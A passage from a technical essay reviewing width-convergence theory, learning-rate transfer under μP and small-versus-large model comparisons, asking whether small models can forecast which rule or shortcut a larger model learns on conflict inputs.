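A larger dataset can also remove the ambiguity. Suppose one training example in a million is a conflict input labelled according to the intended rule. If a small model trains on 100,000 examples, its data will probably include none of these, and both rules will fit. If a large model trains on 10 million, its data will include about ten. The large model may then learn the intended rule because only that rule fits all its data, and an experiment on the small model could not have revealed this.

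Even with the steps and data fixed, the theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it can't be used to work out how wide a network must be to come close to the limit. Yang and Hu say that a version with explicit bounds is possible. The required width may depend on the task, on *t* and on the input. Conflict inputs may well need more width than ordinary ones, because training keeps correcting the outputs on training inputs at every width, which pulls narrow and wide networks towards the same targets, but it doesn't correct the outputs on conflict inputs. Finding the width needed in practice requires measuring trained models directly.

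Convergence is least informative when two rules are nearly tied. As in the earlier example, the sign of a weak preference may not settle until models are wider than the small one, and if the preference is exactly zero in the limit, its sign is unpredictable at any width. When language models write text, a slight difference between two models' outputs can also change which word is chosen if two candidates are close, and from then on the models are responding to different texts.

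The theorem also assumes a fixed order of training data. The effect of the random initial weights disappears as width grows, but two data orders can still lead to different limits, one that follows the shortcut and one that doesn't. Experimenters usually let the seed determine both the initial weights and the data order, as with the BERT copies that varied so much on word-overlap sentences. Greater width might remove only part of that variation. Applying the theorem directly requires training the small and large models on the same examples in the same order. Otherwise the comparison has to average over many orders.

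For agents, fixing the training sequence is even harder. In the coin game, an agent's moves determine what it sees next, so two agents that act differently early on train on different experience. Yang and Hu think their method could be adapted to reinforcement learning, but their paper doesn't cover it. A proof would have to show that the agent's experience converges along with the network as width grows, including the effect of randomness in its choice of actions.

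Finally, the theorem concerns width with the number of layers fixed. Developers usually make larger models deeper as well, which requires its own scaling rule. Hayou's formula for the best learning rate after one step contains a factor of 1/*L*, where *L* is the number of trainable layers, so tripling the depth cuts that rate to a third. *Tensor Programs V* offers only experimental support for transfer across depth. In its experiments, the best scale for the initial weights did not transfer well across depth, and the other settings transferred only in Transformers that normalize signals before each block instead of after it. Researchers have since developed scaling rules for depth, several of which Sakai and Imaizumi list, but a conclusion about width does not automatically apply to models that grow in both width and depth.

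### Proofs about the learning rate itself

The convergence theorem does not by itself prove that the best learning rate transfers. The best rate is the one with the lowest loss, and it can jump even when the loss curve changes only slightly, for instance if the curve has two low points of almost equal depth. Yang and Hu gave a heuristic argument for transfer, and Hayou's 2025 paper presents the first proof.

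The proof covers networks that have no nonlinearities, at any depth. They are trained on squared error with full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole dataset at every step. The first and last layers keep their initial weights, although Hayou says the result extends to training them too. The dataset and the number of steps stay fixed as the width grows.

In such a network, the output after *t* steps is a polynomial in the learning rate, with coefficients that depend on the random initial weights. Hayou uses the central theorem of Yang and Hu's framework to show that each coefficient approaches a fixed number as width grows. The loss as a function of the learning rate therefore approaches a fixed curve. Since this curve slopes downwards at a learning rate of zero and eventually rises, its lowest point lies at a positive, finite rate. If there is only one lowest point, the best learning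 rate converges to it as width grows. Hayou assumes there is only one for training beyond the first step.

After one step, only the term proportional to the learning rate remains in the infinite-width limit, so the loss is a quadratic function of the learning rate. After two steps, much higher powers remain, so Hayou gives an explicit formula for the limiting best learning rate only in the one-step case. In that case, the gap between the best learning rate at width *n* and its limit shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*n*. In experiments at widths from 128 to 8,192, the gap shrank like 1/√*n* up to a width of about 1,024 and then shrank faster, which Hayou cannot yet explain.

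The first stage of this proof is more useful for forecasting rules than the conclusion, because the coefficients converge for any fixed input and not only for the training data. Since the best rate converges too, the conflict output approaches a limit even if each width trains at its own best rate. After one step on a dataset of *m* examples, Hayou's limiting output on an input *x* is

$$f(x) = \frac{\eta L}{m\,d}\,\bigl(y_1\,x\cdot x_1 + \dots + y_m\,x\cdot x_m\bigr),$$

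where *d* is the size of the input, *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y<sub>m</sub>* are the training labels, and each dot stands for the inner product of *x* with a training input. Take a single training example with features (*a*, *b*) and label 1, and the conflict input (*a*, −*b*). At the best learning rate, the training output is 1 and the conflict output is (*a*² − *b*²)/(*a*² + *b*²), the same value as in the two-weight model. The difference is that *a* and *b* now belong to the input and cannot change with width, so the preference carries over. The depth *L* cancels as well: a deeper network needs a lower learning rate but gives the same conflict answer after this one step.

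Sakai and Imaizumi (2026) address the restriction to a fixed number of steps by letting the number of steps *T* grow with the width *n* while the dataset stays the same. They study a linear network in which only the middle matrix learns, so training is equivalent to linear regression on fixed random features. Transfer is "fast" in their sense if the extra loss from reusing a narrow network's learning rate becomes negligible compared with the difference in loss between the narrow network and the infinite-width limit. They prove that, under further conditions on the data, transfer is fast if *T* grows more slowly than √*n*, and that the ratio of the extra loss to this difference is then of order *T*/√*n*.

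This condition lets the number of steps grow only slowly with width. Quadrupling the width doubles √*n*, so in the long run the number of steps must grow by less than a factor of two. In the growing-horizon experiment, the width increased from 256 to about a million while the number of steps rose from 5 to 16. A language model whose data grow with its parameters takes far more steps relative to its width. The condition is sufficient, so transfer might survive faster growth, but this theorem doesn't show that it would.

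The same paper shows that a convergent learning rate may imply little, even about the training loss. In one case, where all the patterns in the training data are equally strong, the best rate converges at the usual 1/√*n* pace, but transfer is not fast because the extra loss from reusing a narrow network's rate shrinks no faster than the loss gap. In the growing-horizon setting, Sakai and Imaizumi also find that certain small deviations from the infinite-width network change the lowest achievable loss without shifting the best learning rate to leading order. This resembles the two-weight model, whose conflict answer could change without affecting the loss.

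There is still no general proof of learning-rate transfer for the networks that people actually use. In Hayou's experiments, the best rate also remained stable in ReLU networks trained with Adam, but the proof doesn't cover them. Sakai and Imaizumi name deep and nonlinear networks as the next step, and Kalra and Barkeshli consider existing theory inadequate to explain why μP transfers learning rates so well in language models. A general proof would not necessarily help to forecast which rules or goals a network learns. It would cover conflict inputs if it showed, as Hayou's does, that outputs converge on every input, but not if it dealt only with the training loss.

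## Why the best learning rate is stable, and where it is not

Since no general proof covers the networks people actually train, the reasons for learning-rate transfer have to come from experiments. Those reasons also affect what transfer can tell us about learned rules. If the best rate stayed the same because small and large networks were learning the same function, every successful transfer would be some evidence of a shared solution. But if the rate depends on only part of what a network learns, transfer doesn't show whether the rest is shared. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti argue for the second possibility in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*.

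### How quickly the best rate has to settle

They compare a network of width *n* with its infinite-width limit. As before, L(ν; *n*) is the loss of a width-*n* network trained at log learning rate ν, ν\*(*n*) is its best rate, and L\*(*n*) is its loss at that rate.

| Gap | Definition | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss gap, *a<sub>n</sub>* | $\lvert L^*(n) - L^*(\infty)\rvert$ | How much the two networks differ in loss when each trains at its own best rate |
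| Hyperparameter gap, *b<sub>n</sub>* | $\lvert \nu^*(n) - \nu^*(\infty)\rvert$ | How far apart the two best rates are |
| Transfer gap, *c<sub>n</sub>* | $L(\nu^*(n);\infty) - L^*(\infty)$ | The extra loss of an infinitely wide network trained at the narrow network's best rate |

If the loss converges as width grows, some transfer is guaranteed. Suppose the narrow network's loss is within ε of the infinite-width loss at every learning rate. Then training the infinitely wide network at the narrow network's best rate gives a loss at most 2ε above its minimum. If the infinite-width loss curve is bowl-shaped around its lowest point, this extra loss, *c<sub>n</sub>*, shrinks in proportion to *b<sub>n</sub>*², the squared distance between the two networks' best rates. Under mild further conditions, it follows that the transfer gap *c<sub>n</sub>* shrinks at least as fast as the loss gap.

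Transfer is fast if the transfer gap, *c<sub>n</sub>*, shrinks faster than the loss gap, *a<sub>n</sub>*. If *a<sub>n</sub>* falls as *n*<sup>−α</sup> and *b<sub>n</sub>* as *n*<sup>−β</sup>, then *c<sub>n</sub>* falls as *n*<sup>−2β</sup>, so transfer is fast exactly when β > α/2. For example, if α = 0.5, making the network 16 times as wide reduces the loss gap to a quarter of its value. The transfer gap also falls to a quarter if β = 0.25, but it falls to 1/256 if β = 1. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, for large budgets, tuning a small model and then training one large model saves computation over tuning the large model directly if and only if β > α/2.

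When transfer is fast, the best learning rate stops changing with model scale well before the loss does. *Tensor Programs V* likewise described the best learning rate settling before the learned function does.

μP does not guarantee fast transfer. The paper proves that transfer is fast for one hyperparameter of a simpler model, the penalty on large weights in a regression on random features. There the loss gap shrinks as 1/*n* and the transfer gap at least as fast as 1/*n*². But a two-layer network trained under μP to tell whether a point in 64 dimensions lies inside or outside a sphere behaved differently. Its best rate kept drifting as width grew, and the hyperparameter gap shrank only about as fast as the square root of the loss gap, which is the slow case. Ghosh and colleagues speculate that this target is so hard for a two-layer network to approximate that networks of realistic width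 don't track the infinite-width limit.

### Splitting the loss reduction

One explanation for why the best learning rate usually settles early splits the fall in loss during training into the part that comes from a few leading directions and a remainder.

The first step is to smooth the training path with a running average of the weights, which removes most of their tendency to swing back and forth between steps. Along the smoothed path, the change in loss at each step is close to the sum, over all weights, of the gradient times the change in that weight. In the experiments, adding these sums over all steps gave almost exactly the total fall in loss.

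The next step treats each weight matrix separately. If *G* holds the gradients for one matrix and Δ*W* the changes to its weights in one step, the method forms

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(G^\top \Delta W + \Delta W^\top G\right).$$

The eigenvalues of *S* add up to that matrix's contribution to the change in loss. Each eigenvalue belongs to one direction in the space of the layer's units. The *k* eigenvalues largest in absolute value form the leading part, and the others form the remainder. Suppose one step lowers the loss by 0.010, with four directions contributing 0.006, 0.003, 0.0006 and 0.0004. With *k* = 2, the leading part is 0.009 and the remainder is 0.001. Summing each part over all matrices and steps splits the total change in loss over training the same way.

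Ghosh and colleagues conjecture that the leading part settles quickly as width grows, and its best learning rate with it, while the remainder depends too little on the learning rate to move the overall optimum much. In the simplest case,

$$L(\nu; n) = T(\nu) + R(n),$$

where *T* comes from the leading part and is the same at every width, and *R* falls as the network gets wider. The lowest point of *L* is then the lowest point of *T* at every width, however far *R* falls and whatever the wider network learns in the process. A real remainder has some slope, and it can shift the optimum by at most that slope divided by the curvature of *T*.

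### Language models trained with Adam and with Muon

The main experiment trained a four-layer Transformer in the style of Meta's Llama models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using Adam under μP. It tested five widths from 128 to 2,048 and nine learning rates, with results averaged over three seeds. The best learning rate at width 128 was also essentially optimal at 2,048. The loss converged much more slowly. Its gap to the infinite-width limit shrank as about *n*<sup>−0.52</sup>, where *n* is the width, so making the network 16 times as wide would close only about three quarters of the gap.

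With *k* = 60, the leading part followed nearly the same curve at every width throughout training and accounted for most of the fall in loss. The remainder provided most of the benefit of extra width, especially late in training. Across learning rates, the leading part of each narrower network nearly matched that of the widest one. The learning rate that minimized the leading part was close to the best rate for the total loss, and the remainder varied less with the learning rate.

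For the comparison across learning rates, Ghosh and colleagues chose *k* separately for each width and rate, using an algorithm that searches for values at which the leading parts agree and the remainder is flat. Such a search will tend to find a favourable split if one exists. They call their evidence qualitative and the mechanism a conjecture.

They then changed the optimizer. Muon computes an update matrix from recent gradients and rescales it so that weak directions get as large a step as dominant ones. Dion is a related optimizer with a rank setting that limits how many directions it rescales this way.

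| Training set-up | Using the best rate from width 128 at larger widths | Agreement of the leading part across widths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-style, Adam | Almost no loss in performance | Up to about 60 directions |
| GPT-2-style, Adam | Almost no loss in performance | Approximate, but weaker in narrow networks at low rates |
| Llama-style, Muon | Clearly suboptimal at large widths | Up to about 10 directions |
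| GPT-2-style, Muon | Slightly suboptimal, although the best rate moves | Depends on the learning rate |
| Llama-style, Dion, rank at most 128 | Almost no loss in performance | Close only between the two widest networks |
| Llama-style, Dion, rank half the width | Clearly suboptimal at large widths | Similar to Muon |

The Muon results fit the conjecture, since Muon spreads the fall in loss over many more directions and its best learning rate is less stable. The Dion results fit less well, because limiting Dion's rank restored transfer without making the leading part as uniform across widths as it was with Adam. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that optimizers of this type need a different way of splitting the loss.

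In Sakai and Imaizumi's shallow linear networks, a single direction accounts for the whole linearized change in loss at each step, both in cases where transfer is fast and in one where it isn't. Concentration in a few directions therefore can't be the full explanation. How finite-width deviations change the loss near the best rate also matters. Still, Sakai and Imaizumi found deviations that change the loss while barely moving the best rate, which is broadly consistent with the conjecture.

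The experiments compared losses and learning rates, so they don't show that small and large models trained with Muon disagree more about which rule to follow than those trained with Adam. Muon's better overall performance made up for its poorer transfer.

### Easy and hard images

Ghosh and colleagues studied two-layer networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, with widths from 128 to 8,192, to see what the leading directions were learning. They scored each image by the average rank of the directions responsible for the change in its loss, weighted by each direction's share of that change. For example, if 90% of the change comes from the first direction and 10% from the eleventh, the score is 2. In a network of width 128, the average score was about 13, so the network learned most images mainly through the leading directions.

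The lowest-scoring images were visually simple pictures of aeroplanes, which the network learned early. The highest-scoring images were more complex pictures from several classes, which it did not learn well. The set of lowest-scoring images also varied less across networks of different widths and seeds than the set of highest-scoring images.

The team then evaluated the same trained networks on parts of the validation set and found that the stability of the best learning rate depended on which images they used. On the 25% of images with the lowest scores, transfer was almost perfect, and the best rate was close to the one for the whole set. On the 5% with the highest scores, the best rate fell noticeably as width increased, and rates copied from the narrow network worked less well.

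The scores that defined these two groups came from a single network of width 128. Since networks agreed less about the hard images, scores from a wide network might have selected a somewhat different 5%. The experiment also covers only small image classifiers, and the paper leaves a similar test on language models to future work.

### Where a conflict input might fall

If this account is right, the best learning rate depends mainly on what networks of every width learn to about the same degree, so we can infer little from it about what they learn differently. A wide network could learn an extra rule that narrower ones don't, without any visible change in its best learning rate.

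The experiments did not include conflict inputs, so it is unknown whether these resemble the hard images. A shortcut is often a simple, strong feature that a network learns early. If it belongs to the leading part, networks of all widths may learn it to a similar degree, and a small model's preference for it could carry over to a larger one. But the remainder may contain whatever corrects the shortcut. For example, on the word-overlap sentences on which the copies of BERT differed, a narrow model might learn the overlap rule through its leading directions, while a wide model might learn the same rule and also enough syntax to override it. Either outcome would be compatible with a stable best rate.

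Even when the leading part matches between a narrow and a wide network, the method has compared only how much loss the first *k* directions remove. It can't match the directions themselves one to one, because the two networks' weight matrices have different sizes. In the two-weight model, a single direction removes all of the loss, the same amount in both networks, and leaves nothing in the remainder. The two networks still give opposite answers on the conflict input.

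Ghosh and colleagues point out that settings copied from a small model can be suboptimal if the large model is used mostly on hard examples. Developers usually choose the learning rate by average loss, so conflict inputs will have little effect on that choice if they are rare.

### Curvature and the pace of learning

An earlier paper, *Why do Learning Rates Transfer?* (Noci, Meterez and colleagues, 2024), attributed transfer to sharpness, the curvature of the training loss in the direction where it curves most. Sharpness stays consistent across network sizes under μP and its extension to depth. As in the two-weight model, it limits how high the learning rate can go. Wide and narrow networks with the same sharpness therefore have the same limit, and if the best rate lies just below that limit, it will be stable too.

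Ghosh and colleagues object that it remains unclear how sharpness relates to the best learning rate, rather than the highest usable one. The explanation has a more basic limitation for learned rules, because a network has as many curvatures as weights, and sharpness is only one of them. Two networks can have the same sharpness but differ in all the flatter directions, and directions that change only the answers to conflict inputs are completely flat for the training loss.

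Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, questioned whether μP's own reasoning holds during real training runs. They measured how much each update changes a layer's output *Y* relative to its size:

$$\frac{\|\Delta Y\|}{\|Y\|} = r\,\frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\|W\|}.$$

The alignment ratio *r* is how well the update lines up with the layer's inputs, divided by how well the existing weights do. At the start of training, the weights are random and barely line up with the inputs, but the updates line up well, so *r* grows as √*n*. μP compensates by making the relative weight change smaller in wider layers.

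In Llama-style training runs, *r* soon fell to about 1 in both narrow and wide networks. From then on, μP's adjustment would make the wide layers learn too slowly. Batch size partly explains this drop. When an optimizer averages gradients over many examples, the output for each example changes partly because of its own gradient and partly because of interference from the others. If the examples were independent, the interference would be about √(*B*/*n*) times as large as the example's own contribution, where *B* is the number of examples in a batch and *n* is the width. The runs used about a million tokens per batch, so at width 2,048 this factor would be about 23. The theory assumes that the width is much larger than the batch.

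Weight decay corrects the problem. At each step it shrinks every weight by a factor of 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay setting. Eventually the shrinking balances the growth caused by updates, and the relative weight change settles at a level proportional to √(ηλ). If a network is made 16 times as wide, μP divides η by 16. The standard form of weight decay keeps λ the same, so the relative change settles at a quarter of its previous level. The independent form multiplies λ by 16, which leaves that level unchanged. In models with up to a billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, the learning rate transferred well with the independent form and poorly with the standard one.

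On this account, μP's learning-rate scaling mainly keeps the early updates of wide networks small, much like warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually at the start of training. Kosson and colleagues got good transfer without μP's scaling by adding an exponential warmup, although it sometimes needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. A longer linear warmup did not work as well.

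If transfer continues after μP's assumptions have failed, then successful transfer is poor evidence that μP is working as intended, or that the network is near the infinite-width limit whose outputs the convergence theorem describes. The quantity that weight decay stabilizes also measures only how far a layer's output moves, not which features the movement strengthens.

The same study found that as image classifiers trained on ImageNet became wider, smaller relative changes gave the lowest training loss, but larger ones gave the lowest validation loss. The best learning rate therefore depends on the chosen measure, even when no conflict inputs are involved.

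### Transfer without the full μP recipe

In their study of the embedding layer, Kalra and Barkeshli traced μP's advantage to a different source. They started from a standard parameterization for AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay, that already lowers every layer's learning rate as 1/*n*. This parameterization differs from μP in four ways: the embedding learning rate, the initial size of the output weights, the normalization layers' learning rate, and the attention scaling. They trained GPT-style models with all 16 combinations of these choices, at widths from 128 to 2,048.

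They judged each combination by how well a smooth formula fitted its losses, whether an error in the learning rate became more or less costly as width grew, and how low the loss would be at very large width. The second measure extends the condition for fast transfer. It uses the exponent

$$\kappa = \alpha - 2\beta + \gamma,$$

where γ describes how the curvature of the loss around the best rate changes with width. If κ is negative, the same relative error matters less in wider networks. With γ = 0, this is the condition β > α/2 again.

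Changing only the embedding learning rate was enough to make the standard parameterization match μP on all three measures. Without that change, the formula's error was about three times as large as under μP, because unstable training made the losses noisy. The embedding learning rate mattered most early in training. Raising it then removed the instability, while lowering it early in a μP run raised the final loss by 0.1 to 0.2. Kalra and Barkeshli used one seed per configuration and models of up to about a billion parameters.

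The repaired standard parameterization and μP start with output weights of different sizes, and the theory doesn't imply that they lead to the same trained function. Since both transfer well, we can't infer from good transfer which function a family of models is approaching. The repair could even change which rule the models learn, as unequal learning rates can in the two-weight model.

The two groups also disagree about weight decay. Kalra and Barkeshli found that their most stable parameterizations transferred well without it. Weight decay made the losses easier to fit with a formula, but it worsened performance at large width when the number of training steps was fixed. When they gave each model 20 training tokens per parameter, errors in the learning rate harmed performance more at scale if weight decay was higher. Kosson and colleagues also saw some transfer without weight decay, but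 they attribute it to a separate mechanism, in which the weights keep growing until the relative size of an update no longer depends on the peak learning rate. Several mechanisms can apparently produce a stable best learning rate, so the stability alone does not show which mechanism caused it.

Results with other scaling rules also indicate that transfer depends partly on the data. Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, combined the standard parameterization with a separate learning rate for each kind of layer. According to Kosson and colleagues, who adopted this simpler scheme, it transfers as well as full μP in practice, or better. Haas and colleagues, who explained why standard networks tolerate larger learning rates than theory had suggested, found that transfer under such layerwise rates broke down on every image dataset they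 tried. The same scaling rule can therefore work on text and fail on images, so success on ordinary training data may not extend to a dataset built around conflicts.

### Where the best rate moves

In the two-weight model, the best learning rate could also shift while the learned rule stayed the same. Something similar happens in networks that multiply their input by a chain of single weights, which Zhang, Latham and colleagues studied in *Optimal learning rate scaling depends on data in deep scalar linear networks*. The best way to adjust the learning rate for depth in these networks depends on the data, and rules that ignore the data fail to transfer. But each network computes a constant times its input, so networks of any depth that fit the same data equally well have learned the same constant and agree on every possible input, whatever their best learning rates were.

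A shift in the best learning rate may sometimes reflect a change in how a network learns. Ghosh and colleagues trained two-layer networks under μP on a target that depends on 15 of the 64 input numbers. As width grew, the best learning rate approached about 0.1, then jumped at width 8,192, because the curve of loss against learning rate had two low points and the other became the lower. They suggest that the two layers offer different ways of reducing the loss, and that the more effective way may change as the network widens. The first layer can change both the direction and the strength of its features, while the second can change only their strength. When they divided the second layer's learning rate by 50, the curve had roughly one low point, transfer became more stable and the loss was lower. All of these networks were learning the same unambiguous target, so the jump doesn't show that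 they learned different rules, but it is a reason to check whether networks on either side of such a jump use the same mechanism.

In *Learning Rates Do Not Transfer Across Double Descent*, Kalra and Barkeshli report another sharp change. Double descent is a pattern in which test error falls as a model grows, rises near the size at which the model can just fit its training data exactly, and then falls again. The best learning rate for test performance was fairly consistent among models below that size and among models above it, but differed sharply between the two groups. Weight decay and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the examples) each made transfer more reliable, through different mechanisms.

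This transition could affect which rule a model learns, whether or not it shows up in the learning rate. Suppose a shortcut fits 99% of the training examples and the remaining 1% contradict it. A model too small to fit everything may follow the shortcut and get the exceptions wrong. A model above the transition can fit the exceptions too, either by learning the intended rule or by keeping the shortcut and memorizing them, and its learning rate won't show which it has done. It is therefore useful to check whether both models can fit the exceptions before using the small one to forecast the large one's behaviour on such data. If only the large one can, the small model's errors may come from its limited capacity and be weak evidence of which rule the large model will learn.

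## Comparisons of small and large models trained on the same data

The convergence theorem doesn't give the width at which a network's outputs stop changing much, so researchers train small and large models on the same data and compare them. Most of these studies compare average loss or test scores. Some compare outputs on individual inputs, and a few use inputs unlike the training data.

### Answers and activations at different widths

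In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained networks of many widths under μP and tracked their losses, outputs on individual held-out inputs and internal activations throughout training. For each held-out input, they compared each network's raw output for the correct answer with that of the widest network, which they used as a proxy for the infinite-width limit.

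On all three main datasets, this distance shrank steadily as the networks got wider. The distribution of activations within a layer, the internal similarity between inputs and the attention patterns of Transformers converged too. Harder tasks needed wider networks:

| Training data | Network | Length of training | Width at which networks roughly agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-5m, five million small images | ResNet-18 | One pass | 128 |
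| ImageNet, about a million photographs | ResNet-18 | Four passes, with altered copies of the images | 512 |
| WikiText-103 | Four-layer Transformer that fills in masked words | One pass | 4,000 |

These widths come from the loss curves, so models may need to be even wider to agree on every individual answer. The small models people use for tuning can be much narrower, such as the one in the GPT-3 demonstration, which was 256 units wide. The figure of 4,000 doesn't carry over directly to a different model and dataset, but a network of width 256 is probably much too narrow for its answers to match those of a large language model.

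Agreement also weakened as training went on. On ImageNet and WikiText-103, networks of different widths had the same loss curve at first, but the narrower ones later had higher loss. The longer the training, the wider a network had to be to stay close to the limit. Late in training, the loss at width *n* closely followed the formula *Cn*<sup>−β</sup> + *D*, but β differed between the two datasets and was not close to 1, the value predicted by the theory of small finite-width corrections. This is another reason not to rely on a 1/*n* curve for long training runs. Vyas and colleagues limit their conclusion to a fixed training time and make no claim about runs that lengthen as the network widens.

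Agreement across widths also depended on the scaling rule. Under the neural tangent parameterization, networks in the same range of widths differed, and wider ones learned more slowly. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) reports that the training curves of different widths come together sooner when feature learning is stronger. In short runs with 100 seeds, Haas and colleagues found that μP networks stayed closer to their infinite-width limit than networks under the standard or neural tangent parameterization.

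This is good evidence that sufficiently wide μP networks give similar answers on ordinary inputs and use similar activations to reach them. However, the held-out inputs were of the same kind as the training data, so the experiments did not test conflict inputs.

Vyas and colleagues also computed the tangent kernel of each trained CIFAR-5m network and found a difference between widths that curvature would not measure. The kernel's eigenvalues, which set how fast the network can learn each pattern in the data, were nearly the same at every width, but the patterns differed, and in narrower networks more of the task fell into patterns that are slow to learn. This resembles the two-weight model, but the difference in the real networks was smaller and did affect the loss.

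### Why averaging over seeds can't repair a narrow network

As in the two-weight example, a narrow network's answer differs from the infinite-width one by a systematic shift and by scatter between seeds. For seed *i* and input *x*,

$$f_i(x) = f_\infty(x) + d_n(x) + \varepsilon_i(x),$$

where *d<sub>n</sub>* is the shift shared by all networks of width *n*, and ε<sub>*i*</sub> is the seed's own deviation, which averages zero. Averaging the outputs of *E* networks shrinks the scatter by a factor of √*E* but leaves *d<sub>n</sub>* exactly as it was.

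Vyas and colleagues separated the error that networks of the same width share from the error that varies with their initial weights. To do this, they averaged the predictions of networks that saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. Averaging lowered the loss of narrow networks somewhat, but even a large ensemble of them did worse than one wide network. At narrow widths, the shared error was much larger than the error that varied. They call the shared error the "bias of narrower width", which is different from inductive bias.

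If the shared error on a conflict input is large enough, averaging over networks makes a wrong forecast look more certain. In the earlier two-weight example with drift, networks of width 64 had an average conflict output of +0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, while the infinite-width value was −0.1. The average of 100 such networks would still be about +0.3, but its standard deviation would be only 0.02. Someone forecasting from this average would confidently predict that very wide networks follow the shortcut, but they would follow the core feature. Detecting the shift requires training at several widths as well as with several seeds.

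Vyas and colleagues used loss on ordinary data to compare the systematic effect of model size with the variation between training runs. The balance between the two may differ on inputs where the rules a model could have learned give different answers. For example, the copies of BERT varied far more on word-overlap sentences than on ordinary ones.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that when data are limited and training repeats them many times, adding models to an ensemble leads to a lower eventual loss than enlarging a single model. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), four-member ensembles had validation losses 0.12 to 0.20 nats lower than the corresponding larger single models (the nat is the usual unit for language-model loss). Repetition lets each model overfit, and averaging the models' predictions reduces the resulting error. Similarly, when Vyas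 and colleagues trained networks repeatedly on images with half the labels wrong, some ensembles of narrower networks beat ensembles of wider ones. But an ensemble with a lower loss than a large model may still give different answers, so these results don't show that averaging small models can predict which rule the large model will learn.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, split the avoidable part of a language model's loss in the same spirit:

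$$\text{average member's loss} - E = (\text{average member's loss} - \text{ensemble's loss}) + (\text{ensemble's loss} - E).$$

*E* is an estimate of the lowest loss that any model could reach. The first bracket measures disagreement between ensemble members, and the second contains the errors they share. Both shrink as models grow, but the shared errors shrink faster. For one family of models trained on web text, the fitted exponents imply that ten times as many parameters would cut the disagreement by about 31% and the shared error by about 42%. Most ensembles had a higher loss than a single larger model with the same total parameters or training compute, although the gap generally narrowed with size.

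They also found that disagreement between seeds could be several times higher on specialized material such as chess games, chemical formulas and formal proofs than on ordinary text, so agreement on ordinary text may overstate agreement elsewhere. In another experiment, they trained copies that shared the first part of a run and then saw the remaining data in different orders. Copies that separated halfway through disagreed about 63% less than fully independent runs did. By the same fitted formula, copies that shared only the first 0.5% of training would disagree about 8% less. Data order alone can therefore produce most of the usual variation between seeds, and making models wider does not necessarily remove that part.

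### Equal loss and different results on later tasks

Larger models usually have lower loss, so a fair test of the effect of size has to compare models at the same loss. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) did this with artificial text generated from random grammars, chains of hidden states, and the language model OPT. Using this text let them calculate the lowest loss any model could reach. They then trained models of different sizes until their losses were close to that minimum, where all the models predict nearly the same probabilities for missing words.

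To test whether the models were equally useful for other tasks, the team froze each one and trained a linear classifier on its internal activations. One task was to identify a grammatical category in the sentence. At nearly equal pretraining loss, classifiers trained on the larger models were more accurate at this task by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points on the three kinds of text.

Factors other than model size also affected later performance. A second comparison used a model trained on the grammar data with an extra objective designed to worsen its later performance without raising its loss. A third used a "look-up table", a hypothetical model whose internal activations are the correct word probabilities.

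| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training, 235 million parameters | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the spoiling objective, same size | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table has the best possible loss but the worst results on both tasks. Good predictions therefore don't determine how a model represents text internally, and that representation affects what the model can learn from further training.

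Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage of larger models to a flatter loss around their solutions. Even a perfect language model can't predict every word with certainty, so gradient descent on small batches never stops moving the weights. They prove that, under certain conditions, this remaining noise moves the weights towards solutions where the loss has less total curvature. A large network can reproduce any smaller one, so the flattest solution available to it is at least as flat. On the grammar data, as model size increased at almost constant loss, total curvature fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and accuracy on one task rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. This correlation doesn't establish that flatness caused the better accuracy.

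They also give an example in which flatness selects between two ways of fitting the same data. Each training sentence contains equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, with one bracket hidden. A model can find the hidden bracket by counting the others and choosing the type that is one short, or it can memorize the sentences using many random features. Both solutions predict the training data perfectly, but Liu and colleagues prove that the flattest solution has features that also allow a new output layer to count brackets in random strings, where the two types need not balance. The theorem doesn't compare model sizes, but combined with the point that larger networks can reach flatter solutions, it suggests one way size could change which rule a model prefers. Whether the flatter solution is also the intended one would depend on the task.

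The experiments mostly measured average accuracy on tasks drawn from the same artificial text as the pretraining data. They show that models with equal loss can differ internally, but they don't show that small and large models give different answers when a shortcut fails.

### When loss does predict test scores

Results on real text suggest the opposite. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets of questions and problems. When they plotted test score against pretraining loss, models of every size fell on the same curve. A 1.5-billion-parameter model late in training scored about the same as a larger model that had reached the same loss earlier.

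Models of every size scored at chance on school and professional exam questions and arithmetic word problems until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The score of a small model whose loss stays above that level therefore can't be used to predict how a larger one will do. Du and colleagues also checked published curves for Meta's LLaMA models and found one exception, early in the training of the 65-billion-parameter version, which they suspect came from smoothing in the original plots.

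Du's results conflict with those of Liu and colleagues less than they appear to. Liu's models were near the lowest possible loss on simple data, where models can differ in what they have learned but have almost the same loss. Du's models were still far from that minimum, and a difference in loss reflected a large difference in what they had learned.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, examined the same relation across more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved copies of models during training). They related a model's loss on general text to its loss on the correct answers to test questions:

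$$L_{\text{test}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}}.$$

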